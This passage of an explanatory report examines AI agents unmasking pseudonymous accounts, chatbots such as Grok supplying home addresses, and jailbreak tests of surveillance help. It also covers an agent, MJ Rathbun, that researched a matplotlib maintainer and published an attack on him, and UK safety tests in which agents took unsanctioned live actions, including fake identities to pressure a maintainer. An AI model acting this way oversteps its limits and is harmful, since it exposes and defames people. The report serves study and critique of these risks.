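The number of wrong names stays the same while the number of correct names falls. The employer in the last row has a list of 83 supposed forum members, 76 of whom have no connection to the accounts.

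Laura Brandt could be wrongly matched to an anonymous account even if she has never posted anonymously. Suppose a chemistry teacher in her forties, who runs and has no public profile, anonymously posts bitter remarks about a head teacher. Laura fits the same description but does have a public profile, so an agent could name her instead. She might never be told about the match, and if she were, she would have trouble proving that the account isn't hers.

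An attacker can reduce such errors by raising the threshold, but will then find fewer true matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their attack could still find at least 9 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to confirm this. With matches so rare, one wrong name per 5,000 unmatched accounts would mean at least two wrong names for every right one. Their figure must therefore come from a threshold at which none of the roughly 5,000 unmatched accounts in the test received a name. Finding no errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06 percent. At that rate, a million accounts with 100 true matches would yield 9 right names and about 600 wrong ones. The true rate may be far lower, and the researchers call their conclusion a conjecture.

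They also argue that a cautious attack's guesses are likely to be right in any setting, because an attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often on average profiles than on test profiles. Even if the error rate carries over, their own formula shows that precision does not. To set the threshold properly, the attacker would need to know roughly how many of the accounts have a match, and usually can't know that.

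### Real interviews and synthetic ones

In October 2026 Li returned to the Anthropic interviews, working with Jianing Wen. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews, most of them with ordinary professionals rather than scientists. The first pass produced confident answers for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the agent had found Anthropic's dataset online and identified that instead of a person.

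Because an agent searches differently each time, Wen and Li repeated the promising cases up to four times. They accepted a name only if it came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Names for 43 interviews, or 3.4 percent of the total, passed this test. Wen and Li call them verified matches, but passing only shows that the agent was consistent. It could find the same wrong person four times, for instance because that person's website ranks high in search results. The rule could also have excluded correct names that came up only once or twice.

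To measure accuracy, Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews about real people. They chose people who had introduced themselves by name on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work, and collected facts from the web pages these people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview around the facts, leaving out names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges tried to tell these interviews from real ones and were right 49 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. Wen and Li tested 15 set-ups of various models, most of them with web search but without access to r/IAmA. The best five each named between 47.0 and 48.3 percent of the subjects.

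The rise from 3.4 to 48 percent does not measure progress, because the two tests used different kinds of interviews and different scoring rules. The synthetic interviews describe people who had sought publicity, among them 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives. The details in these interviews came from web pages, so a search had a good chance of leading back to those pages. A real office manager's account of her working day may contain nothing that anyone has put online. The scoring of the synthetic interviews was also more generous, since an answer counted as correct if any of the names in it was right, whereas scoring for the real interviews required the same name repeatedly.

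The same considerations explain most of the earlier results. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried, or 27 percent, but those 33 had described research that presumably led to published papers. The Hacker News users had written about their working lives under accounts they openly linked to their names. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as estimates for the general population, and the same caution applies to the 67 percent.

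Occupation made a large difference even among the people in the synthetic interviews. Averaged across all set-ups, the agents' confident answers correctly identified 51 percent of the professors and 6 percent of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while dozens of actors share the credits of a single film. Confident answers were also correct less often for actors (48 percent) than for professors (90 percent).

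Search was the hardest step. The best set-up retrieved a page with the subject's name for only 53 percent of the interviews, but once the name appeared in the results, agents identified the subject 91 percent of the time. Three models with freely downloadable weights could also name between 15 and 28 percent of the subjects without any search, using what they had learned in training. Taking down a web page would therefore not always prevent people this visible from being identified.

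### Personal details without a name

An agent can learn a good deal about an account's owner without finding a name. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four agents. One plans, one fetches posts, one infers personal details and one removes contradictions and duplicates. In an example modelled on real posts, a user turns down a small sports car because he is six foot five, and mentions in another discussion that he lost his father young. AutoProfiler adds both facts to his profile.

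AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 details about each of 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and agreed with every one that the system had rated as high-confidence, which was nearly all of them. Nobody knew who the users were, so the researchers could check only whether the posts supported the details, not whether the users had told the truth.

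Fewer than 5 percent of the users had revealed an outright identifier, but many had mentioned their region, education, health or family. Du and colleagues also report that people who disclosed sensitive matters tended to avoid identifying ones. The scoring practically guarantees this result, so it is not reassuring evidence about how people behave. The researchers ranked ten kinds of information by sensitivity and by how easily they identified someone, and one ranking is almost the reverse of the other. A user who writes mainly about health would score high for sensitivity and low for identifiability however careless he was.

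To see how far the details narrowed the search for a name, the researchers entered them by hand into LinkedIn's search filters. For each of the ten users with the most identifying details, five or fewer profiles remained. For one of them, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender alone left a single profile, and that person's age and language also matched. The researchers could not confirm the match. Someone without a LinkedIn profile could have written the posts, which is another instance of the missing candidate problem.

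Another test compared users by how much they had written. An average of 88 LinkedIn profiles remained possible for users with fewer than 300 comments, compared with 10 for those with more than 800. Each group had only five users, but the trend is consistent with the film test.

### How far a pseudonym still protects

Lermen and colleagues conclude that "pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online". Their argument, as in the dossier experiment, is about the cost of an investigation. They do not claim that language models notice things a skilled investigator would miss. Paleka told CyberScoop that if someone's safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them, "this security model is now broken".

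The results depend on how much a person has written and on who is in the database. An account with a handful of posts about one film reveals very little that the attack can use, and the attack can't match a person who has no public profile. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts*, the practical effect may be limited for people who already take anonymity seriously, keep their accounts separate and give away few personal details. The evidence supports this, but opening a new account is not enough. The researchers split users' Reddit histories in two, with a year's gap between the halves, as if each user had stopped posting and later started again under a new account. The attack reconnected two thirds of them because they still had the same jobs, towns and hobbies.

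So the conclusion is too broad for everyone, but sound for people who have a public career and have written hundreds of posts about their own lives. Many of them opened their accounts years ago, when the risk was small, and few could now list everything they have mentioned since. Lermen and colleagues partly accept the reply when they write that the danger grows with each detail posted.

Organizations that publish interviews or medical stories face a similar problem, because the usual way to anonymize a text is to remove the names. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their synthetic interviews whose subjects at least one agent had already identified. They used software to mask names, places and organizations, but at least one agent still identified the subject in 85 percent of the interviews. A job description combined with a project and a date was often enough. Replacing true details with plausible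 false ones worked better, cutting the agents' average accuracy from 75 to 34 percent. But some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors, and researchers using the altered interviews would be studying invented facts.

An instruction to protect privacy reduced average accuracy further, to 22 percent, but this drop overstates the protection. When agents withheld a name, they had already retrieved it in 37 percent of cases, and in 58 percent they still described the person in revealing detail. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can also leave the instruction out. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads of posts and that AI companies watch for misuse, but they doubt that companies can reliably detect an attack whose steps, like IcebergExplorer's, each look harmless.

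Better models will probably put more people at risk of being identified. On the same 143 interviews, before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42 percent of the subjects with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95 percent. This comparison overstates the trend because the two models differ in size, but old posts stay online, and later agents may identify writers whom the agents of 2025 could not.

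## Home addresses on request: what AI assistants refuse and what they supply

Someone who has learned a person's name, whether from an unmasked account or a staff list, may next want that person's home address. Journalists and researchers have asked several public AI assistants for such addresses. The answers depended heavily on which company ran the assistant and how the user asked.

### Grok and 33 private names

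In late 2025, Dave Portnoy, founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph of the vandalized front lawn of his Florida home. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, then appeared to reveal the exact address on the social network X. Portnoy is famous, and a determined stranger might have found the house anyway. A second reporter at the same news site, Futurism, tried the free web version of Grok on people who are not public figures.

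For *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré gave Grok 33 names with short requests for an address. Ten answers contained the person's correct, current home address, seven contained a former home address, and four contained a correct work address. In a dozen other cases, Grok returned details of other people, often as a list of similar names, and asked for more information to refine the search. It flatly refused once. These counts add up to 34, so the categories overlap or the dozen is approximate.

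The hit rate for current home addresses is therefore 30 percent, but Harrison Dupré does not explain how she chose the names, which affects the rate because a homeowner with a rare name is easier to find than a tenant with a common one. The single refusal is better evidence, because a working safeguard would have stopped the requests regardless of the names. Some of the lists were dangerous too. In two cases Grok offered a choice between two lists, one of which included the right person's current address, and anyone who knew that person's approximate age could probably have chosen the right list.

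About nineteen of Grok's results were out of date or belonged to somebody else, so an angry visitor who relied on them would have reached a stranger's home more often than the right one. Grok also frequently added phone numbers, e-mail addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses, which Harrison Dupré had not asked for.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined comparable requests. xAI did not respond to a request for comment. Its terms of service prohibited users from "violating a person's privacy", but Grok immediately complied with requests to do so. Grok's model card, which describes the model's safeguards, did not list stalking or requests for personal information among the harmful requests that its filters should reject.

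Harrison Dupré considers the defence that Grok only searches databases that already publish these addresses, generally without breaking federal privacy law, and points out that the databases are crowded and hard to read. Grok compared them with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. Practical obscurity depended on this comparison being tedious.

### A refusal and a follow-up question

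Sherman (2026) asked four other assistants for a home address, and all four (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI) refused. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, published the test in January 2026 as *Dear Chatbots*. The test was easy to pass because he asked for "someone's" address without naming anyone, so there was nothing to look up. The Futurism test used real names and is better evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude withhold addresses, although Harrison Dupré doesn't report how many names she tried on them.

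Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find an address, and both told him. Gemini named several companies that supply addresses and described the public records that contain them. ChatGPT at first gave only general categories, with more warnings about harassment, but it listed ten companies when he asked for names. Sherman thinks ChatGPT's answer was slightly better because the user had to ask a second time. Asking again takes only a few seconds, so the difference seems small.

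Sherman concedes that the same user could have learned all this from a search engine, and he puts the main blame on the companies that sell the addresses. His criticism of the assistants still holds in part, because refusing to give an address protects hardly anyone if the assistant then explains where to buy it.

### What 70.6 percent measures

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, a 2026 study by Hussain and Nicholas Vincent at Simon Fraser University, tested 110 surveillance requests on ChatGPT's public website, on topics ranging from camera networks to disinformation. Half were in plain language and half were jailbreaks, worded to get around the model's safeguards. The final set ran in May 2026, with each request in a new session without a login, to match what a first-time visitor would get.

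Seventeen of the requests concerned individuals and asked for help with tasks such as profiling a person, inferring where someone lives, or identifying the owner of an anonymous account. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 12 of the 17, or 70.6 percent. One human coder gave each answer a one if it substantively did what the request asked and a zero if it did not, including when it offered only general remarks inside a disclaimer. The figure therefore counts useful explanations, not correct addresses as in the Futurism test. Because the scoring ignored severity, a rough outline counted the same as a detailed plan.

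The 70.6 percent rate comes from only 17 requests, so scoring one answer differently would have moved it by six percentage points. The 17 mix plain requests with jailbreaks, which Hussain had developed by trial and error, keeping the kinds that worked on ChatGPT in a pilot. Over all seven categories, ChatGPT complied with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. The two sets described different scenarios, so the gap does not measure how much the jailbreaks raised compliance. Hussain writes that such rates describe the chosen requests and not the model, so the 70.6 percent does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps people who want to track someone down.

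Relying on one human coder is a smaller problem. Claude and GPT-5 scored the same answers under two sets of instructions and agreed with the human between 84.5 and 95.5 percent of the time. When Claude disagreed, the human had usually been stricter. Hussain added GPT-5 as a check because Claude had helped draft the requests.

The content of the answers is more informative than the refusal rate. When asked to classify people by their politics, ChatGPT explained the approach but declined to write the program. In three other answers, it said it was refusing but supplied working code for a narrower version of the same task. Two automatic classifiers from earlier safety research did not label such answers as harmful. A developer who measures safety by counting refusals could record these answers as successes.

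Hussain grants that much of this guidance already exists in manuals and forums. An assistant can gather it, fit it to the user's situation and answer follow-up questions. This probably matters little to a skilled investigator but much more to someone who would not know where to start. The study did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

### Meta AI and a mother in Utah

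In all these tests a person came up with the request, but in September 2026 Meta AI suggested a question to Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Robins had posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. The suggested question, shown beside the video, was about who the child was. Robins told Futurism that nothing she had posted on the account gave her children's names.

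She clicked, and the answer named both girls. Another suggested question produced their ages, inferred from birthday posts and birth announcements, including a newborn photo of one girl that their grandmother had shared. Relatives had posted much of this material over several years. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) quotes Robins as saying that the assistant then displayed a line about pinpointing her location. Meta responded that the feature had "missed the mark" and that the company had fixed the cause. *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident register, also mentions deleted photographs, but the summary is AI-generated and is weak evidence for that detail.

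The accounts rest mainly on what Robins saw on her own screen. She may have been entitled to see her relatives' posts, and an assistant that respected each post's audience would not have shown the same pictures to a stranger. So the case does not prove that Meta AI would identify a child for anyone who watched the video. It does reveal a gap in the usual safeguards, which screen what users request, because a person who never meant to investigate a child might click on a question the software wrote.

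### What developers promise

OpenAI wrote in the system card for deep research, its research agent, that it had strengthened "privacy protections around personal information that is published online" before releasing the agent in February 2025. The company accepted that personal information can need protection even when it is already on the web.

Another safeguard limits what a model learns in training. OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a tool that detects and masks personal information in training data and distinguishes, for example, an official business address from a private person's contact details. This should reduce the personal information a model can reproduce from its training, but it doesn't affect addresses found through live search, which most research agents use.

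Usage policies place some of the responsibility on customers. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid users to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute other people's private or sensitive information without authorization. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models to track someone's physical location or communications without consent, and Google's policy for generative AI bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. These rules are broader than a ban on giving out addresses, and as written they cover many of the dossiers that agents now produce. Their effect in practice depends largely on what counts as private and on whether the company notices violations.

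AI companies sometimes detect users who build surveillance tools. Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, which it attributed to China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring human rights demonstrations on social media. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a series of surveillance operations between January and July. State-linked organizations, contractors and spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run them, in some cases against dissidents living abroad. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital repression, then urged AI companies to notify the people affected and preserve evidence. Every case in their commentary came from Anthropic's report. Such reports show outsiders that some enforcement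 exists, but not how many operations the company missed.

### The landlord, the half-brother and the former girlfriend

Three people could send an assistant identically worded requests, each giving a full name and a town and asking where that person lives. One is a tenant who wants to be sure that a landlord is genuine before paying a deposit. Another is a woman who has lost touch with her half-brother since their father's funeral. The third is a man looking for a former girlfriend who moved away to escape him.

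The assistant could ask for a reason, but the man could easily lie and claim to be a brother. A rule that protects only private individuals would also go wrong, because it would protect the landlord but not Portnoy, a public figure whose house strangers had already vandalized. Answering every request would put a few people in mortal danger, but refusing them all would fail the tenant and the half-sister, and people like them presumably far outnumber stalkers. The volunteers whom Paleka and colleagues surveyed did not agree on a general rule either.

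An assistant may do better to consider what its answer contains than to guess why the user wants it. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved from "hard refusals" to "safe-completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. The tenant needs to know whether the landlord owns the flat, but doesn't need the landlord's home address. The half-sister could send a message through a relative or an old employer, leaving her brother free not to reply. In Sherman's test, ChatGPT offered to help write a message asking the person for the address. Some people, such as those who deliver court papers, have good reasons for needing the address itself, and under this approach they would have to find it elsewhere.

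Partial help can also be useful to a stalker. Gemini's second answer to Sherman withheld the address but gave a way to get one. A developer would have to decide which directions for finding an address are as dangerous as the address itself, and that again depends on who is asking.

### Split tasks, open weights and tools built for doxxing

Refusals also fail when a user splits the work into small pieces, as Chen and colleagues' program did. An AI company would learn more by watching an account over time than by looking at any single request, but it would have to monitor its customers more closely to protect other people's privacy.

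Even that option disappears with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't see the requests or close the user's account, and the user can alter the model's behaviour. Refusals offer weak protection even when companies run their own services, because a user whom three assistants turn away can try a fourth. When Grok answered in December 2025, the more cautious responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did little to protect the 33 people in the Futurism test.

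Users of an anonymous imageboard known for harassment campaigns have made several AI doxxing tools since October 2025, according to Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*. Antipov, reporting on the same research, counts at least three. The makers connected existing language models to databases of leaked personal data rather than training their own models. In March 2026, one of them announced an agent that supposedly produced a complete report from a single request, with almost no human involvement.

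That description comes from the tool's maker, and nobody has published a test of its accuracy. Users of the imageboard warned one another that the models could mix up different people or invent details. Harassers may not care much about such errors, but someone who shares a target's name could face threats because of the other person's leaked records. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals.

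Antipov concludes that the technology has already spread beyond the imageboard, citing mentions on another harassment forum and in a chat channel. Open Measures wrote in September that AI doxxing was still largely confined to the imageboard. Open Measures has a commercial reason to stress new threats, since it sells monitoring to corporate security teams, so its more cautious statement is more believable. The four reports are a minimum because they include only what the researchers could find.

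### Data brokers and the laws on deletion

Screenshots from the Futurism test show a data broker cited as the source of at least some of the addresses. People-search companies, one kind of data broker, copy public records, link them to named individuals and sell the result. They often charge a few dollars or less and, Sherman writes, rarely make any serious check on the buyer. Abusers have used these companies for decades to find and attack people who had left them, and more recently attackers have used the companies to find public servants.

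In *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Barnett (2026) writes that doxxing is hard to guard against because the person doing it can often use legal and accessible means. Sherman thinks AI companies share responsibility for that. They argue that they may collect any publicly available information to train their models, and he expects them to keep defending this freedom, which data brokers also depend on. But a legislature could let companies train models on public text and still forbid them to sell a named person's home address.

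Unlike an assistant's refusal, removing an address at the broker takes it away from every tool that relies on that broker, including open-weight models and those made for harassment. But removal doesn't erase copies that have already leaked.

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, makes such removal easier. Residents previously had to contact each broker separately, and few could name even ten. The act required the state's privacy agency to build the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents in January 2026 and sends a single request to every registered broker. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete the data they hold on the people listed, and keep deleting any they collect later. A broker that fails to delete can owe $200 per request for each day of delay.

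The act exempts information that government bodies lawfully make public, and people-search companies take many of their addresses from government records. Brokers must also match each request to the right person, so they may miss an entry under an old or misspelt surname. A similar law would do little for Laura Brandt, because an agent can read her address in the town's planning register without going through a broker.

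New Jersey's Daniel's Law covers addresses that appear in public records, but only for a limited group. In July 2020, a lawyer who had compiled a dossier on the federal judge Esther Salas came to her home disguised as a delivery driver, shot and killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. The law, passed that November, lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their close relatives demand that a company stop disclosing their home address or unlisted telephone number. The company must comply within ten business days or owe at least $1,000 for each violation.

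In 2024 Atlas Data Privacy, a company to which about 19,000 people had transferred their claims, began suing more than a hundred data brokers and similar businesses under the New Jersey law. The defendants argued that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing them for publishing true information. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2024, reading the law to require at least negligence. The companies appealed, and in 2025 the federal appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what degree of fault the law requires. The answer also matters to AI companies, because the law applies to any business that makes a protected address available after a valid notice, and on its wording that could include a chatbot's operator. A stalking victim who holds none of the offices listed in the law has no claim under it.

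## The agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun researched a software maintainer and published an attack on his character that gave his full name. Its operator said nobody had told it to investigate him. The chatbots that gave out home addresses, by contrast, were answering someone's question.

The maintainer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps decide which changes go into matplotlib, software for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. It has about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a surge of poor contributions written with AI had strained the volunteers, so matplotlib now required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it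 to work online with little supervision.

### From a rejected change to a public attack

On Tuesday 10 February the agent proposed using a faster function to join columns of numbers. According to its blog post of that day, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of the slower function in 20 files, and the project's automatic tests failed almost immediately. It then cut the proposal to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

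Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the task was meant for human contributors. The agent recorded its next steps in a log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the label "Research the target", it fetched Shambaugh's profile from GitHub, the site where matplotlib keeps its code, and searched for his earlier contributions. It found at least seven accepted changes that made the software faster. One had improved speed by 25 percent, compared with 36 percent for the agent's own change. The agent then wrote a post of about 1,100 words, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, published it on its blog and linked to it under the closed request. In the accompanying comment, the agent told Shambaugh, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

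The log contains no record of a search beyond GitHub. Shambaugh says the agent also looked for personal information on the wider internet and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The lessons in the log include "Research is weaponizable".

Shambaugh later reconstructed the timing from GitHub's public data. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack about eight hours in. It also published an apology before the 59 hours ended, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

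### What was true in the post

The post combined some correct facts with a misleading comparison and a good deal of guessing.

| The agent's claim | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI agent had made it | True, but the project had set this task aside for beginners, and its policy requires a human who understands the code |
| Nothing was wrong with the code | Misleading. The first version failed the tests, and the maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines |
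| He was a hypocrite, because his 25 percent gain went in and a 36 percent gain did not | Beside the point, since speed was not his reason for closing the request |
| He felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom" | A guess about motive |

The agent introduced the last claim as what it thought had happened, but a few lines later wrote, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." The guess fits the facts badly. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, measured it and written up the solution, which took him longer than making the change would have. He then left the change for a newcomer to learn how to contribute, which someone anxious to keep such work for himself would be unlikely to do. He also says the post contained hallucinated details, but doesn't list them.

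One of his readers objected that a beginner who had done the same work and was then told nobody wanted it would have been angry too. That is a fair complaint about how the project chose its training task, but it doesn't support the charge of prejudice.

Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His count is informal, but the pattern is plausible because checking the post meant reading a technical argument on another site, which few people will do for a stranger.

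### A personality file in plain English

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. Shambaugh reprints the operator's statement and the agent's instructions. The agent was supposed to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also supposed to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

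An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which it reads at the start of each session. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also contained the instruction "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private material, but described everything else as "fair game".

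The file contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how tame it was, because people who want a model to behave badly usually have to trick it with elaborate jailbreaks. The agent also did not follow the file consistently. Its public post about a volunteer's insecurity is hard to reconcile with the file's rule against being an asshole.

OpenClaw agents can also rewrite their own personality files. The operator said they did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed. But "amendment" is misspelled in the free speech line, an error language models seldom make, so a person probably typed at least part of it. The file also included an instruction to notify the user of any change. If the agent did write those lines, it either ignored that instruction or sent a notice that the operator overlooked.

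### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent.

The GitHub record makes the last of these very unlikely. A person working by hand does not keep regular hours through three nights, or research and write two posts of about a thousand words in such quick succession. The posts also read like machine-written text, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a looser structure and a different kind of apostrophe. But this evidence shows only that software wrote the attack. The operator could have asked for it in one sentence and left the agent to do the rest, and Shambaugh has no log of the messages between them. Daniel Feenberg made the same objection in a comment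 under *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), arguing that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Shambaugh therefore has to rely on motive to argue that the operator didn't directly order the post. Nobody had much reason to expect the post would attract attention. The agent apologized and attacked no one else, which would be odd for a troll's tool, and the operator could have stayed silent. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the personality file could be an invention. The operator's denial, as reprinted, also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", which from the context is probably a slip for "did not".

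Shambaugh's 75 percent estimate is a personal judgement, and he had called the attack autonomous before most of this evidence came in. The estimate still seems reasonable, as long as "autonomous" doesn't mean that the operator played no part. The operator had repeatedly told the agent to answer maintainers without asking first and had given it a blog to publish on, so it could publish a reply without further orders.

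### Invented quotations in Ars Technica

Several news outlets covered the attack. The technology site Ars Technica published an article without contacting Shambaugh, and it included quotations attributed to his blog that he had never written. His blog blocked AI agents, and he guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made up plausible ones when it couldn't open the page.

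Ars took the article down and admitted in a brief statement that AI had fabricated the quotations. Its senior AI reporter apologized and accepted responsibility. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. The story was mostly correct, but the statement's vague wording had led some readers to conclude that the attack itself had never happened as described.

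One of the invented sentences warned that an agent's inaccurate claims could "become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh might well have said this himself, so an editor looking for something out of character would not have noticed the fabrication.

He still sees the episode as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to blame, more than 1,300 of them commented on the statement, and the site had a reputation to protect. MJ Rathbun had no comparable reason to correct its post.

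### What a later agent would find

Text that one agent publishes can reach other agents through ordinary web search. The public web page carrying MJ Rathbun's attack had Shambaugh's name in its title and address, and a discussion in a widely used project linked to it. Search engines can index such a page. A recruiter's agent that later searches for the name may retrieve the page, summarize it as "accused of prejudice against contributors", and omit that the accuser was software.

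Shambaugh imagined an employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application and being told that he was a "prejudiced hypocrite". He had posted his reply on his blog, which blocked AI agents. He tried to turn the block off but couldn't work out how, so for the time being an agent could open the accusation but not his reply.

When he asked several chatbots to research the affair, they often broke off the conversation. He attributed this to safety filters, but two of his readers suggested that Claude had a different trigger. They said people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes the model stop responding. If so, a few pranksters could prevent Claude from answering questions about the dispute.

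The danger to Shambaugh's career remains hypothetical, and he wrote that his response had worked "for now". But he was unusually well prepared. He recognized that the writer was an agent, had already removed his details from data brokers, and could spend hours that same day writing a rebuttal. Laura Brandt might never have learned of such a post, or might have learned of it only after a school had turned her down.

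### Fake accounts in a British safety test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents put pressure on another maintainer. This time the testers had the transcripts, so they did not have to infer the agents' instructions from activity patterns. The institute had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute gave them internet access and disabled the filters against misuse.

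Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI's finding that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code.

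In both cases, an agent needed a volunteer's approval to complete its task. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an AI, offered harmless code and attacked the maintainer's reputation, while Mythos 5 concealed what it was and offered code meant to do damage. The test makes it somewhat more believable that an agent would act against a maintainer without being told to, but the institute had given its agents a hacking task, whereas MJ Rathbun's job was to fix bugs.

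The institute had given its agents internet access on purpose, but a safety test can also reach the outside world by accident. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the real internet, although its instructions were for a simulation without internet access. The company scanned its test transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Who answers for the post

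An agent cannot pay damages, and Feenberg compares it to a typewriter, which cannot bear responsibility for what someone uses it to write. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike a typewriter, can choose its subject. But the operator is still responsible, having chosen the software, given the agent its accounts and let it publish unread text about strangers.

MJ Rathbun's account countered on GitHub that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also switch an agent off, take away its accounts or require approval before it publishes anything. A commenter pointed out that, if approval had been required, the attack would have remained an unpublished draft until someone approved it. He is building a rival tool and so has a product to promote, but his point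 applies to any agent.

The operator's conduct after the attack is easier to judge than who initiated it. By their own account, when the agent told them about the negative reaction, they replied only that it "should act more professional". They then kept the agent running for days. Even if the attack surprised them, they could have taken it down once they knew about it.

It is less clear what a court could do. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact, and much of the post speculates about his feelings. One of his readers argued that blackmail requires intent, so a person who only told an agent to contribute code might escape a criminal charge if it started blackmailing maintainers. A civil claim for carelessness would not require proof of intent, but the victim would still have to identify someone to sue.

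The operator had made themselves hard to find. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data, and rotated between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh overstated the difficulty in this case when he first wrote that tracing such an agent to a particular computer was impossible in practice, since he later found clues to the operator's location and demographic. In the United States, someone with a plausible claim can also sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order a platform to hand over account records, though these may lead only to a throwaway e-mail address.

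Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identify themselves, make their operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce these requirements. Platforms could apply such rules to accounts that openly belong to agents, as MJ Rathbun's did. The fake identities in the British test would be much harder to catch. If a platform made everyone prove their identity to catch them, it would also expose people who have good reasons to write under pseudonyms. Shambaugh did not publish the clues he found because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public record. The agent has since stopped posting on GitHub.

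## False accusations: the Holmen complaint and the American defamation suits

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and for trying to murder his third son. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reprints the whole answer. The crime never happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and the age gap between the invented boys was close to the real one.

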